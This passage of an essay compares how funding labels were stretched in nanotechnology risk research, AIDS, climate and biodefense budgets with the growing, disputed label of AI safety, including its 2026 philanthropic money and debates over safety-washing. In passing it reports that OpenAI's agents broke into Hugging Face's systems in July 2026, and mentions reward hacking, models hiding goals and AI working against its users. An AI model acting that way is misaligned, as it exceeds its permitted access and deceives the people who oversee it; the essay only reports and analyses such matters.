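The miscounting seems to have come mostly from a change of categories. Until 2004 the initiative sorted research into "grand challenges", one of which was environmental improvement, and agencies had started many of these projects under that heading. The initiative then adopted new categories that didn't fit them. Program managers told GAO that they had put the projects under risk because no other category was closer. The agencies did the relabeling, and the scientists may never have called their work risk research. GAO did not accuse anyone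 of trying to inflate the total.

GAO was fairly positive about the rest of the program, judging that agencies coordinated well and that the other 97 projects broadly matched the government's list of research needs. But projects that matched the list did not always address its top priorities. Of 25 projects on nanomaterials in the environment, only 3 addressed the need that officials ranked first, understanding how the materials affect individual organisms. Eleven addressed the need ranked fourth, learning how the materials move around. However, officials published that ranking in 2007, after these projects had begun.

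### A stricter count of the same year

In 2005, the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which kept its own public inventory of risk research. In comments for the project, Rejeski (2006) put US spending on highly relevant risk research in 2005 at $11 million. GAO's growth figures imply that the official total for that year was about $35 million.

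In February 2008 the government published a strategy for risk research that listed 246 projects from 2006, worth $68 million in total. Denison, in *NNI's new strategy*, criticized the document but credited the government with giving the public a detailed list for the first time. Andrew Maynard, the Wilson Center project's chief science adviser, used the list to check the total. Maynard was a critic who had once helped lead the government's working group on these risks.

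In his testimony to Congress, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) graded the projects by their relevance to risk. Research that focused explicitly on risk, such as a study of a particular nanomaterial's toxicity, was highly relevant. Research that had another aim but bore clearly on risk, such as work on an instrument that can also characterize materials for hazard tests, was substantially relevant. A drug project that happened to produce useful safety data had "some" relevance, and general microscopy with some attempt to apply it to risk was marginally relevant.

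Only 62 of the 246 projects (25%) were highly relevant, and they accounted for about $13 million, less than a fifth of the official $68 million. Here are the competing figures for 2006:

| What the count included | Funding in 2006 |
|---|---|
| Official annual total for risk research | $37.7 million |
| Projects GAO accepted, at five agencies | $30.5 million |
| Official list of 246 projects | $68 million |
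| Same list, highly relevant only | $13 million |
| Same list, highly or substantially relevant | $28.9 million |
| Wilson Center's full inventory, highly relevant only | $20.4 million |
| Wilson Center's full inventory, highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million |

Maynard found a much larger gap than GAO partly because they started from different lists. GAO checked the annual total, which was supposed to contain only work mainly about risk. The list of 246 also included instruments and medical applications, according to a footnote in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*. Maynard agreed that all 246 projects had some relevance and that officials were right to list them, but called the single large sum they published "highly misleading" because they had not graded the projects or given the cost of each.

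The Wilson Center's inventory also included relevant projects that the government had missed. Its broader count came to $37.8 million, almost the same as the official annual total, but the two covered different projects and the match is probably a coincidence. The government had overstated its risk research by a factor of five, by about a fifth, or hardly at all, depending on which list and standard are used.

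The critics also chose a striking comparison. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* compared about $24 million in Europe with the $13 million from the US government's list. Europe's lead would have been only about 16% if it had used the $20.4 million US total in the project's own inventory. The European figure also came from an official document, which may have missed some projects too.

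### Research that serves two purposes

Officials had a serious objection to all these audits: a project can produce valuable information about risk while aiming at something else. For example, NIH pays for research on using nanoparticles to deliver drugs, which requires scientists to learn whether the particles are toxic, whether they build up in the body and how they affect cells. GAO accepted that this work was useful for understanding risk, and that the official total left it out because risk was not its main purpose. NIST likewise told GAO that it did much more research that made risk studies possible than research explicitly about risk.

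A National Research Council committee reviewed the government's strategy and judged that the "vast majority" of the 246 projects had "little or no direct value" in reducing uncertainty for people who make decisions about risk, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics. The National Nanotechnology Initiative replied in its *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009) that the FDA would be unlikely to approve any of the medical products without the safety tests in these projects. It also said that officials had counted only the small part of many medical budgets that paid for such tests.

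Some evidence supports the claim that officials did not count whole budgets. The list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which Maynard rated marginal and estimated to receive $28.6 million a year. Officials put the laboratory's entire category, instruments and measurement, at $26.6 million, so they can't have counted all of the laboratory's funding.

As the objection says, research that isn't mainly about risk can still help people understand risk. A legislator asking how much effort goes into finding hazards should use a narrow count, but one asking how much information about hazards to expect should give partial credit to research with two purposes. If highly relevant work in the Wilson Center's inventory counts in full and substantially relevant work counts at half, the 2006 total is about $29 million. The half weight is invented for illustration, and a realistic weight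 would vary by project.

Partial credit still leaves a problem, because the person running a dual-purpose project chooses which hazards to examine. A drug developer tests the particle used in the drug, delivered the way patients will receive it. A regulator worried about factory workers who breathe in carbon nanotubes for years needs a different experiment. Unless someone pays for that experiment directly, the regulator's question might go unanswered no matter how many drug trials are run.

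This affected a funding decision. The government's 2008 strategy used the list of projects to look for gaps, and stated that the existing balance of funding supported regulatory decisions. It advised against filling the remaining gaps at the expense of fundamental research. The National Academies' committee found this surprising because the strategy had not estimated what the necessary research would cost. The committee thought agencies had "a vested interest in justifying the applicability of current efforts".

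Officials replied that they had set their research priorities in 2006 and 2007, before they had data on the projects. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that they had drawn up priorities to fit existing work, but it doesn't show that the existing work was enough.

### What changed after the nanotechnology audits

GAO's only recommendation in 2008 was to give agencies better guidance on what to report as risk research. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, generally agreed with the findings but saw less of a problem. He wrote that the crosscut budget was "open to reasonable, different interpretations", that agencies already had extensive guidance, and that more of it would not improve coordination. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented because officials had issued no new guidance.

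When GAO repeated the exercise for fiscal year 2010, the share of doubtful projects was the same.

| | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies checked | 5 | 7 |
| Projects reported as risk research | 119 | 236 |
| Projects GAO did not accept | 22 (18%) | 43 (18%) |
| Money reported | $37.0 million | $91.4 million |
| Money in projects GAO did not accept | $6.5 million (18%) | $15.5 million (17%) |
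| NSF money in those projects | $6.4 million of $21.1 million | $10.0 million of $27.1 million |

The two audits don't match exactly. In 2008 GAO said that the rejected projects were not mainly about risk, while in 2012 it said only that this was unclear. The later audit gives a better idea of how agencies chose which projects to report as risk research. NSF officials told GAO that they reported projects with "some relevance" to risk, a much looser test than the official definition. The FDA reported all its nanotechnology research as risk research on the grounds that its mission matched the category, although that mission includes checking whether drugs work. NIH searched for keywords by computer and reported each project entirely in one category, while NSF and NIST could split a project's money among several.

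The program also did not become more diluted. Funding for projects that GAO accepted rose from $30.5 million to $76 million, and its share of the reported total stayed at a little over 80%. Part of the increase came from adding two agencies and part from stimulus money at NIH, but the accepted total would have roughly doubled without them. The reported total also more than doubled, and a legislator who saw this would have been right to conclude that risk research had grown substantially, even though about a fifth of the reported money was for projects GAO did not accept.

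Funding for risk research was higher after the audits than before. The official figure rose from $37.7 million in 2006 to $67.9 million in 2008 and $109.9 million in 2012, then slipped to an estimated $98.9 million in 2015. Funding for nanotechnology as a whole was shrinking faster by then, and risk research's share of the total rose from 2.8% in 2006 to 6.6% in 2015. The audits may have helped by drawing attention to the subject, but it is hard to give them much of the credit, because the increase began before GAO published anything and environmental groups had been asking for more money for years.

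Officials did become more open. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's first reply to the National Research Council objected to a long list of supposed errors, but its *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009), issued a month later, was friendlier and acknowledged "substantial and important recommendations". For its next strategy, in 2011, the initiative published a full list of risk projects from 2009. It warned that the list and the annual total covered different ranges of research, a warning that would have prevented much of the confusion in 2008.

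Maynard testified to Congress about stronger measures in a draft bill, which would have reserved at least 10% of the nanotechnology budget for risk research, created a public database of projects and put one coordinator in charge. The National Academies' committee wanted to go further and separate responsibility for studying the risks from responsibility for promoting the technology, citing Congress's 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress didn't pass the bill, and the later attempts to renew the nanotechnology law listed by the Congressional Research Service also failed. The senators' letter shows that some legislators distrusted the figures before the first audit, but there is no comparable record of how much they trusted them afterwards.

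In 2006, the 10% rule would have required about $135 million of risk research. Agencies could have met part of that by funding new studies and part by counting existing projects more generously. The list of 246 projects already totaled about half the required amount. Maynard's answer was to require that at least $50 million a year go to targeted research on specific questions, which is harder to satisfy by reclassifying other research.

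### AIDS research and a guaranteed share

From the early 1990s until 2015, NIH reserved about 10% of its budget for AIDS research under an informal understanding. This protected the field when other budgets were tight, but it also gave NIH's institutes a reason to find an AIDS connection in work they wanted to support.

In 1996 a panel led by the biologist Arnold Levine reviewed the whole AIDS research program, which then cost about $1.4 billion a year. The panel supported a large program but found that some of the money went to projects with little bearing on the disease. It recommended putting more into vaccines and into research that scientists proposed themselves. AIDS research was especially hard to separate from other immunology, because HIV attacks the immune system and almost any discovery about immune cells might eventually help.

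By 2015 the 10% share had grown to about $3 billion. That August, NIH published a list of priorities for AIDS research, including a vaccine, a cure and better treatments, and checked grants due for renewal against that list. In December it ended the fixed share. From then on, a project had to fit the priorities to receive AIDS money.

AIDS funding stayed near $3 billion for several years and was about $3.3 billion in 2023. But NIH's overall budget had grown much faster, so AIDS research fell to about 7% of the total. Advocates for AIDS research could fairly see this as a loss, since the old rule would have given the field well over $4 billion. The narrower definition and the end of the guarantee happened at the same time, so we can't tell from the later figures how much each one mattered.

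### Climate spending

The White House budget office reported that federal climate funding rose from $2.35 billion in 1993 to $5.09 billion in 2004, an increase of 116%, or 55% after inflation. GAO reviewed these figures in 2005 and could not tell whether spending had really grown that much, because the budget office had changed its methods and categories over the period without always explaining the changes.

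The growth also differed by type of spending. Funding for climate science rose by only 9% after inflation, while funding for technology, such as cleaner energy, rose by 143%. The overall increase would therefore have overstated the growth in research into how the climate works, even if every figure had been correct.

In 2018 GAO examined six agencies closely and found that 94% of their reported climate funding went to programs, such as nuclear energy research, that were relevant to climate change but had another main purpose. The official total had more than doubled in the decade after the first audit, reaching $11.6 billion a year in 2014.

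The 94% is a poor measure of waste. A nuclear reactor that replaces a coal plant reduces emissions by the same amount whatever its designers intended, so a program's main purpose matters less in energy technology than in the study of hazards. The figure is more useful as a warning about arguments that rely on the total. Politicians who say the government already spends $11.6 billion on climate change, or who want to cut that amount, are talking mostly about programs the government might well have funded anyway.

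### Biodefense

After the anthrax letters of 2001, "biodefense" became one of the best-funded labels in American health research. Analysts at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tracked the money every year through agency budgets. For fiscal year 2014 they counted $6.69 billion in programs with biodefense uses. Only $835 million of it, about 12%, was for programs concerned solely with biodefense. The other $5.86 billion also served purposes such as preparing for pandemics and ordinary disease outbreaks.

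The analysts published the two amounts separately, which the nanotechnology officials had not done in 2008. They did not treat the 88% as misreported. A public health laboratory that can identify anthrax can usually identify a dangerous strain of influenza, and a hospital that has planned for one emergency is better prepared for another. A country may prefer to buy protection that serves several purposes, because a bioterrorist attack might never come and influenza arrives every winter.

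The split matters when legislators change the budget. If Congress decided that the threat of bioterrorism had faded and cut every program in the $6.69 billion total by 10%, about $586 million of the $669 million saved would come from programs that also protect people against natural disease. Doubling the money spent solely on biodefense would cost $835 million, which would raise the published total by about 12%. Legislators could not work out either effect from the $6.69 billion total alone.

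## AI safety: a disputed label and a rapid rise in money

Analysts tracking biodefense could separate programs devoted solely to it from the rest because people largely agree on what it is. Researchers have no such agreement about AI safety, and the field's largest philanthropic funder expects to commit nearly twice as much to it in 2026 as in the previous two years combined.

### What the label has covered

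People have used "AI safety" for work on several different dangers:

| Danger | Example of research |
|---|---|
| Human extinction or loss of control | Testing whether a model hides its goals from the people training it |
| Unreliability | Making an image classifier work on blurred or mislabeled pictures |
| Misuse | Measuring how much a chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon |
| Bias and other present harms | Checking whether hiring software treats Black applicants worse |
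| Security failures | Stopping an attacker from planting hidden behavior in a model |

Some research belongs in several rows. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, could help engineers find a hidden goal, a planted behavior, or the reason a system rejects certain applicants.

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the concern with catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AI far more capable than people could end human civilization if its goals conflicted with ours. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gave the phrase a wider audience. It set out five technical problems that researchers could study on existing systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.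 Machine learning researchers could work on that without having a view on whether AI might cause extinction. Engineers had also spent decades making software reliable, but they had rarely called that work AI safety.

### Narrower names for the gravest risks

Drexler's circle switched to "molecular manufacturing" when "nanotechnology" became too broad, and people worried about AI catastrophe have made several similar changes. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity. "Alignment" became the more common term about a decade later. People usually credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with "value alignment", his name for the problem of giving machines objectives that match what humans want. The term refers to one way AI could go wrong, whereas "safety" could also include a robot's emergency stop button.

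The meaning of "alignment" then widened too, and AI companies now use the word for the routine training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, it called the subject "superalignment". The company disbanded the team less than a year later.

Other writers put a qualifier in front of "safety". In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people), or "AGI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini read the term as a signal that the field is about future catastrophe. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined "ML safety" with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", presumably hoping that machine learning researchers would accept it as part of their field.

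"Existential safety" is the most explicit of these names. Andrew Critch and David Krueger used it in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which they wrote because they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of human extinction at length. *ARCHES* openly neglects many other safety and social issues. Yudkowsky has since used "AI notkilleveryoneism", half-jokingly, because no one could mistake it for work on making chatbots polite.

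No large program backed Drexler's narrower names. In AI, the main private funder shares the concern about catastrophe, so a researcher can win a very large grant for "alignment" and needs the broad label less.

### How wide the label should be

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. They argue that a definition restricted to future catastrophes fails both tests, because most experiments in the field use current models and bear on harms of every size. A language model can write both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because it learned from text containing both. They also reject a definition based on the methods of safety engineering, because it would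 exclude work such as philosophical research on whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

They also observe that two teams could run similar experiments and only one might present them as preparation for more capable systems. Funders who require that presentation will favor people who already believe in the catastrophe. Researchers could also easily relabel their work to fit a narrow definition by adding a paragraph about superintelligence without changing the experiments. A broad definition doesn't solve this, because it depends on a project's aims, which applicants describe themselves. It also admits much more existing work without any change of wording.

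Some people fear that research on catastrophe would lose priority under the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would compete on its merits, though they suspect it would not come out ahead. Their reply assumes that a funder can compare an audit of hiring software with a theory of how to supervise a superintelligence. An auditor can count the applicants whom the software treats unfairly, but experts disagree widely about how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. A funder may adopt a narrow definition to avoid making that comparison for every proposal.

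Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also favor a broad framing of AI safety, because the field is already broad. They sorted 383 papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as training data with wrong labels. The smallest covered undesirable behavior and included the few papers that discussed extinction directly. They worry that tying safety to extinction drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt the extinction predictions to resist safety measures. They expect a broader framing to attract more supporters and more funding.

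Their result depends partly on how they searched. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard term in statistics for methods that tolerate noise and outliers. They excluded papers that showed no clear motive of making AI safe, but many researchers whose papers remained may never have called their work AI safety. The review therefore shows how much research could carry the label more than how much actually did. It also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place.

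Some people who favor a narrow definition of AI safety think the field should choose what to work on by the size of the worst outcome. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a grantmaker who supports only projects that might delay or avert a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that other problems won't matter if everyone is dead. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that machines replacing us is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

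A broad label could also lead people to overestimate how many researchers are working on the gravest risks. Silva (2026) provides figures on this in *Whose Safety?*, although the paper argues that AI safety is too narrow. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Only 28 of them were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

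That count is probably too low as a measure of work on catastrophic risk. Many people who fear a catastrophe also value scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI more capable than the supervisor), agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave). Many would add interpretability. The share of core work in Silva's data changes a great deal with each addition:

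| What counts as core work | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| The above, plus scalable oversight, agent foundations and model organisms | 181 | 8.3% |
| The above, plus interpretability | 942 | 43% |

Conference papers also underrepresent work that AI companies and nonprofits publish on their own websites. A skeptic could also object to the last row, since a researcher can study a model's internal workings without any interest in safety.

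Silva objects to the narrow definition because under it, some people's suffering counts as a catastrophe and other people's as mere "bias". Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Some researchers had found that filters meant to block toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but they published this as ethics even though a safety measure caused the harm. Silva notes that most AI companies' safety frameworks have rules for what must happen if a model could help make weapons, but no equivalent rule for racial discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions.

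Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly and assigned most research on social bias to ethics. Silva acknowledges that this is partly why race is absent from the safety papers. As a check, Silva also looked at the words researchers used, regardless of how their papers were categorized. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. This shows that the two groups of researchers write differently, but not which harms should come first.

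### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

A shared label is supposed to bring people together, and two studies have measured whether safety and ethics researchers work with or refer to one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and measured co-authorship, although people sometimes describe their work as a citation study. They considered citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence and co-authorship better evidence of engagement.

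Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. If the authors who worked only on safety or only on ethics had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51%. The links between the camps also depended on few people. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the share of collaborations within one camp to 90.7%.

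The division is less complete among individuals. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords and excluded authors with only one paper from the network. Of the 4,564 who remained, 51% had work that used the vocabulary of both fields. This may mean that many people work on both subjects, or only that some keywords are poor guides to what a paper is about.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers and found that 75% of those on ethics and 60% of those on safety never referred to the other field. Most of the references that did exist were superficial. They had a language model score how seriously each paper dealt with the other field, and it rated 95.4% as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. These small counts are approximate,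 because the researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. The researchers then reconsidered some of their scores after reading the model's explanations.

In their study, the papers that connected the two fields often addressed whose values an AI system should follow, which is a moral question as well as a technical one for the people training the system. None of these 59 papers dealt with robustness to attack, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. A joint program on human values would therefore be more likely to get the two groups to collaborate than a general call for "safe AI", which each group could answer separately.

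Safety research may not be very unified either. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 papers, describes it as closer to "a trading zone" than a single field. AI companies published a lot but collaborated little with outsiders. A small group of researchers who moved between universities and industry held the network together.

### What changed at the renamed institutes

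Governments have been moving away from the label as private money for it grows. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute added a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not otherwise change, and it continued to test advanced models and fund alignment research.

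The US changed more. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute said its purpose was to help advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make voluntary agreements with companies. But the center also had a new purpose, to help the industry compete. The department told it to evaluate rival countries' AI and to guard against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American companies.

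A search of government budgets for "AI safety" would have shown both institutes disappearing in 2025, even though much of the testing continued. The search would have undercounted the work, which is the opposite of the error that relabeling causes in a boom. Something similar happened when NIH grant holders removed the names of population groups from their summaries.

### The money as of December 2026

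Most of the new money for AI safety is private. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

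Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date was $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit established in June 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. Its leader is Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

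Coefficient Giving's annual figures are commitments, which it may pay out over several years. Its recent support for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that might be working against its users, is more than $70 million over two years, and its $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the organization expected to give $2 billion to all causes in 2026. About half of that was for global health charities, so if the whole $1 billion for AI safety came out of the same total, almost nothing would be left for farm animal welfare or biosecurity. Payments spread over several years may explain this apparent conflict.

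Government programs are smaller. Published sums include about $159 million for the British institute, $74 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from NSF and $19.7 million from Australia. This incomplete list totals about $309 million over several years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August. AI companies also pay for outside research through a joint fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared just over $5 million.

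People often mention much larger sums in discussions of AI safety, but these are for philanthropy in general:

| What the money is for | Amount | AI safety only? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| Five government programs, over several years | About $309 million | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, 2026 | $2 billion | No |
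| OpenAI Foundation's planned giving, 2026 | At least $1 billion | No |
| Projected new US philanthropy from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | No |

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Its causes include "AI resilience", which overlaps with safety, and the use of AI against disease.

The $40 billion projection comes from an essay that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May 2026. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of it each year would amount to $37 billion, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The estimate assumed that both companies would go public and keep their high valuations. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the total would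 still be less than 10% of all US philanthropy.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to estimates of annual giving to AI safety. The total would be A × p × s, where A is the donors' philanthropic assets, p is the share they give away each year, and s is the share of those gifts that goes to AI safety. With A at $370 billion, p at 10% and s at 5%, the total is $1.85 billion. If p is 5%, the legal minimum for private foundations, and s is 2%, the total is $370 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Both values of s are invented, and no one knows the real one.

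In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich doubts that donors will give so quickly, since wealthy people have tended to give away about 1 to 1.5% a year. He points out that they can get a tax deduction by putting money into a donor-advised fund, an account with no deadline for giving the money to charity. Berger replies that such funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich adds that the projection could also be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world soon may want to spend their money before it does.

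*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. This figure is not a commitment, and it includes investments as well as gifts.

One of Ransohoff's conditions has now been met. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on November 19, 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, Scripps News reported. Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

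The money Anthropic raised is for its business, and the donations would come from its shareholders. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. When investors valued the company at $380 billion early in 2026, those pledges were worth about $38 billion. At $1.5 trillion, they would be worth about $150 billion, before accounting for dilution from new shares. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Some of them could therefore donate already, but there are no figures yet for how much of the new wealth has reached AI safety.

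### How this boom differs from earlier ones

Congress and several agencies controlled the money for nanotechnology, whereas a few private donors provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Benjamin Todd of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half came from Moskovitz and Tuna, through what is now Coefficient Giving. One organization's view of what counts as core work can therefore determine what a large part of the field does. Other donors may weaken this influence. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the lead of existing organizations like his.

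Having few funders could make relabeling harder or easier. A specialist who chooses each grant may recognize old work under a new title better than an official who adds up budget reports. But Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. It tells candidates for grantmaking jobs that they would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. People working that fast have to rely more on what they already know about a grant applicant, which works better for Redwood than for a chemist they have never heard of.

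The new donors are also closely connected to the companies that build AI, whereas nanotechnology firms did not supply most of the money for studying whether nanoparticles were poisonous. Many future AI safety donors will own shares in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. These donors may sincerely want to reduce the risks and still prefer technical research to campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to development. If so, the label could have a different problem from dilution, and narrow to work the companies are comfortable with.

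In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood, a safety group, to help investigate. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, most of whose money so far has come from Facebook stock. The Next Web points out that if grants from AI shareholders replace that money, a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for such investigations. Congress can cut public programs too, but it doesn't have to when AI investors lose money.

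AI safety has already had a smaller funding boom. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made roughly $32 million in AI safety grants in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return money, and people who had left jobs to start new projects had to compete for much less funding.

### Evidence of relabeling

No one has published an audit of AI safety grants like GAO's audits of nanotechnology risk research. Most of the 2026 grants are too recent to have produced much research to audit. The case that relabeling is happening therefore relies on incentives, the history of other fields and a few indirect signs.

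Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, when they made up 6.4% of all accepted papers. The money committed in 2026 can't have caused this increase. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave many researchers a reason to study language models, and some probably turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Silva classified papers by their titles and abstracts, so researchers who added safety language to existing projects could also have raised the count.

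Some evidence counts against a simple version of that explanation. A first pass through the papers found 3,172 possible safety papers, and a second pass removed 990 in which safety was only a minor topic. If researchers had mostly been adding a sentence about safety to unrelated work, the share that passed the second test should have fallen as the field grew, but Silva reports that it rose. However, a second language model often classified papers differently, and a researcher who relabels work thoroughly will present safety as its main purpose, so that work would pass too.

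Another sign is that 37% of the safety papers did not describe any harm in their abstracts. A paper on the internal structure of a language model, for instance, may describe only what its researchers found. Some of these papers are probably useful to people who want to make AI safer, and others would have been much the same if the label had never become popular. Telling them apart requires expert readers, or tests of whether the methods make systems safer.

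Newcomers to the field will be a clearer test than groups like Redwood, which worked on AI safety before the boom. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after the first conversation. Mathematicians who join could redirect their work toward AI or relabel what they already do. Most of their earlier papers are public, so in a few years it should be possible to see which happened more often.

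## Testing whether work called AI safety makes AI safer

If the mathematicians who join Tsimerman's institute continue their old research and call it AI safety, critics could call that safety-washing, which means presenting work as improving AI safety when it does little to improve it. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look better for the environment than they are. Scholl's example was a company that trained models to operate other software and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018.

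Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, worked out the comparison in more detail. A hotel that asks guests to reuse their towels saves on laundry and looks green. Similarly, an AI company can choose the kind of safety research that suits it, use "safety" to mean that its chatbot doesn't insult anyone, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. Vaintrob worried that people would then work for or invest in companies they would otherwise avoid. A company that gets credit for safety with little effort also has less reason to do work that makes its AI safer.

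Scholl and Vaintrob were mostly describing company publicity, which is a different problem from mislabeled research. An outsider would check a company's publicity by asking what its safety team costs and whether the team has ever stopped a product, but would check a research label by reading the project or testing its results. The two problems can occur separately, since a company can advertise excellent research that has no influence on its products, and a professor with no publicity department can relabel a grant proposal. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which shares its title with Scholl's post, describes a third problem, in which people treat a paper as safety research because a famous safety researcher or a company's safety team wrote it.

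### Whether safety-washing requires intent

In an online argument about a research fellowship at Anthropic, critics said that some of the fellows' projects were really capabilities research. A defender answered that at least four-sixths of the research was aimed at safety, and that safety-washing is by definition intentional. Another defender preferred to call the disputed papers bad safety research, because "safety-washing" sounded like an attack on people the defender knew to be sincere.

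The other side replied that most greenwashing isn't a conscious scheme. A scientist at a tobacco company may sincerely believe the company's research is honest. On this view, work is safety-washing if the employer's financial interests explain it better than concern about risk does, whatever the researcher believes.

A researcher's intent matters in deciding whom to blame and perhaps what to do, because a sincere researcher may change course after hearing a good argument. It matters much less to a funder, who gets the same research for the same money whatever the intent. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, so the available tests are based on the work.

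### The capabilities-correlation test

Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to decide what counts as safety by measurement instead of verbal argument. They tested benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. If a model's score on a "safety" benchmark depends mainly on how capable the model is, a company can raise the score by building a more capable model and report the result as progress on safety.

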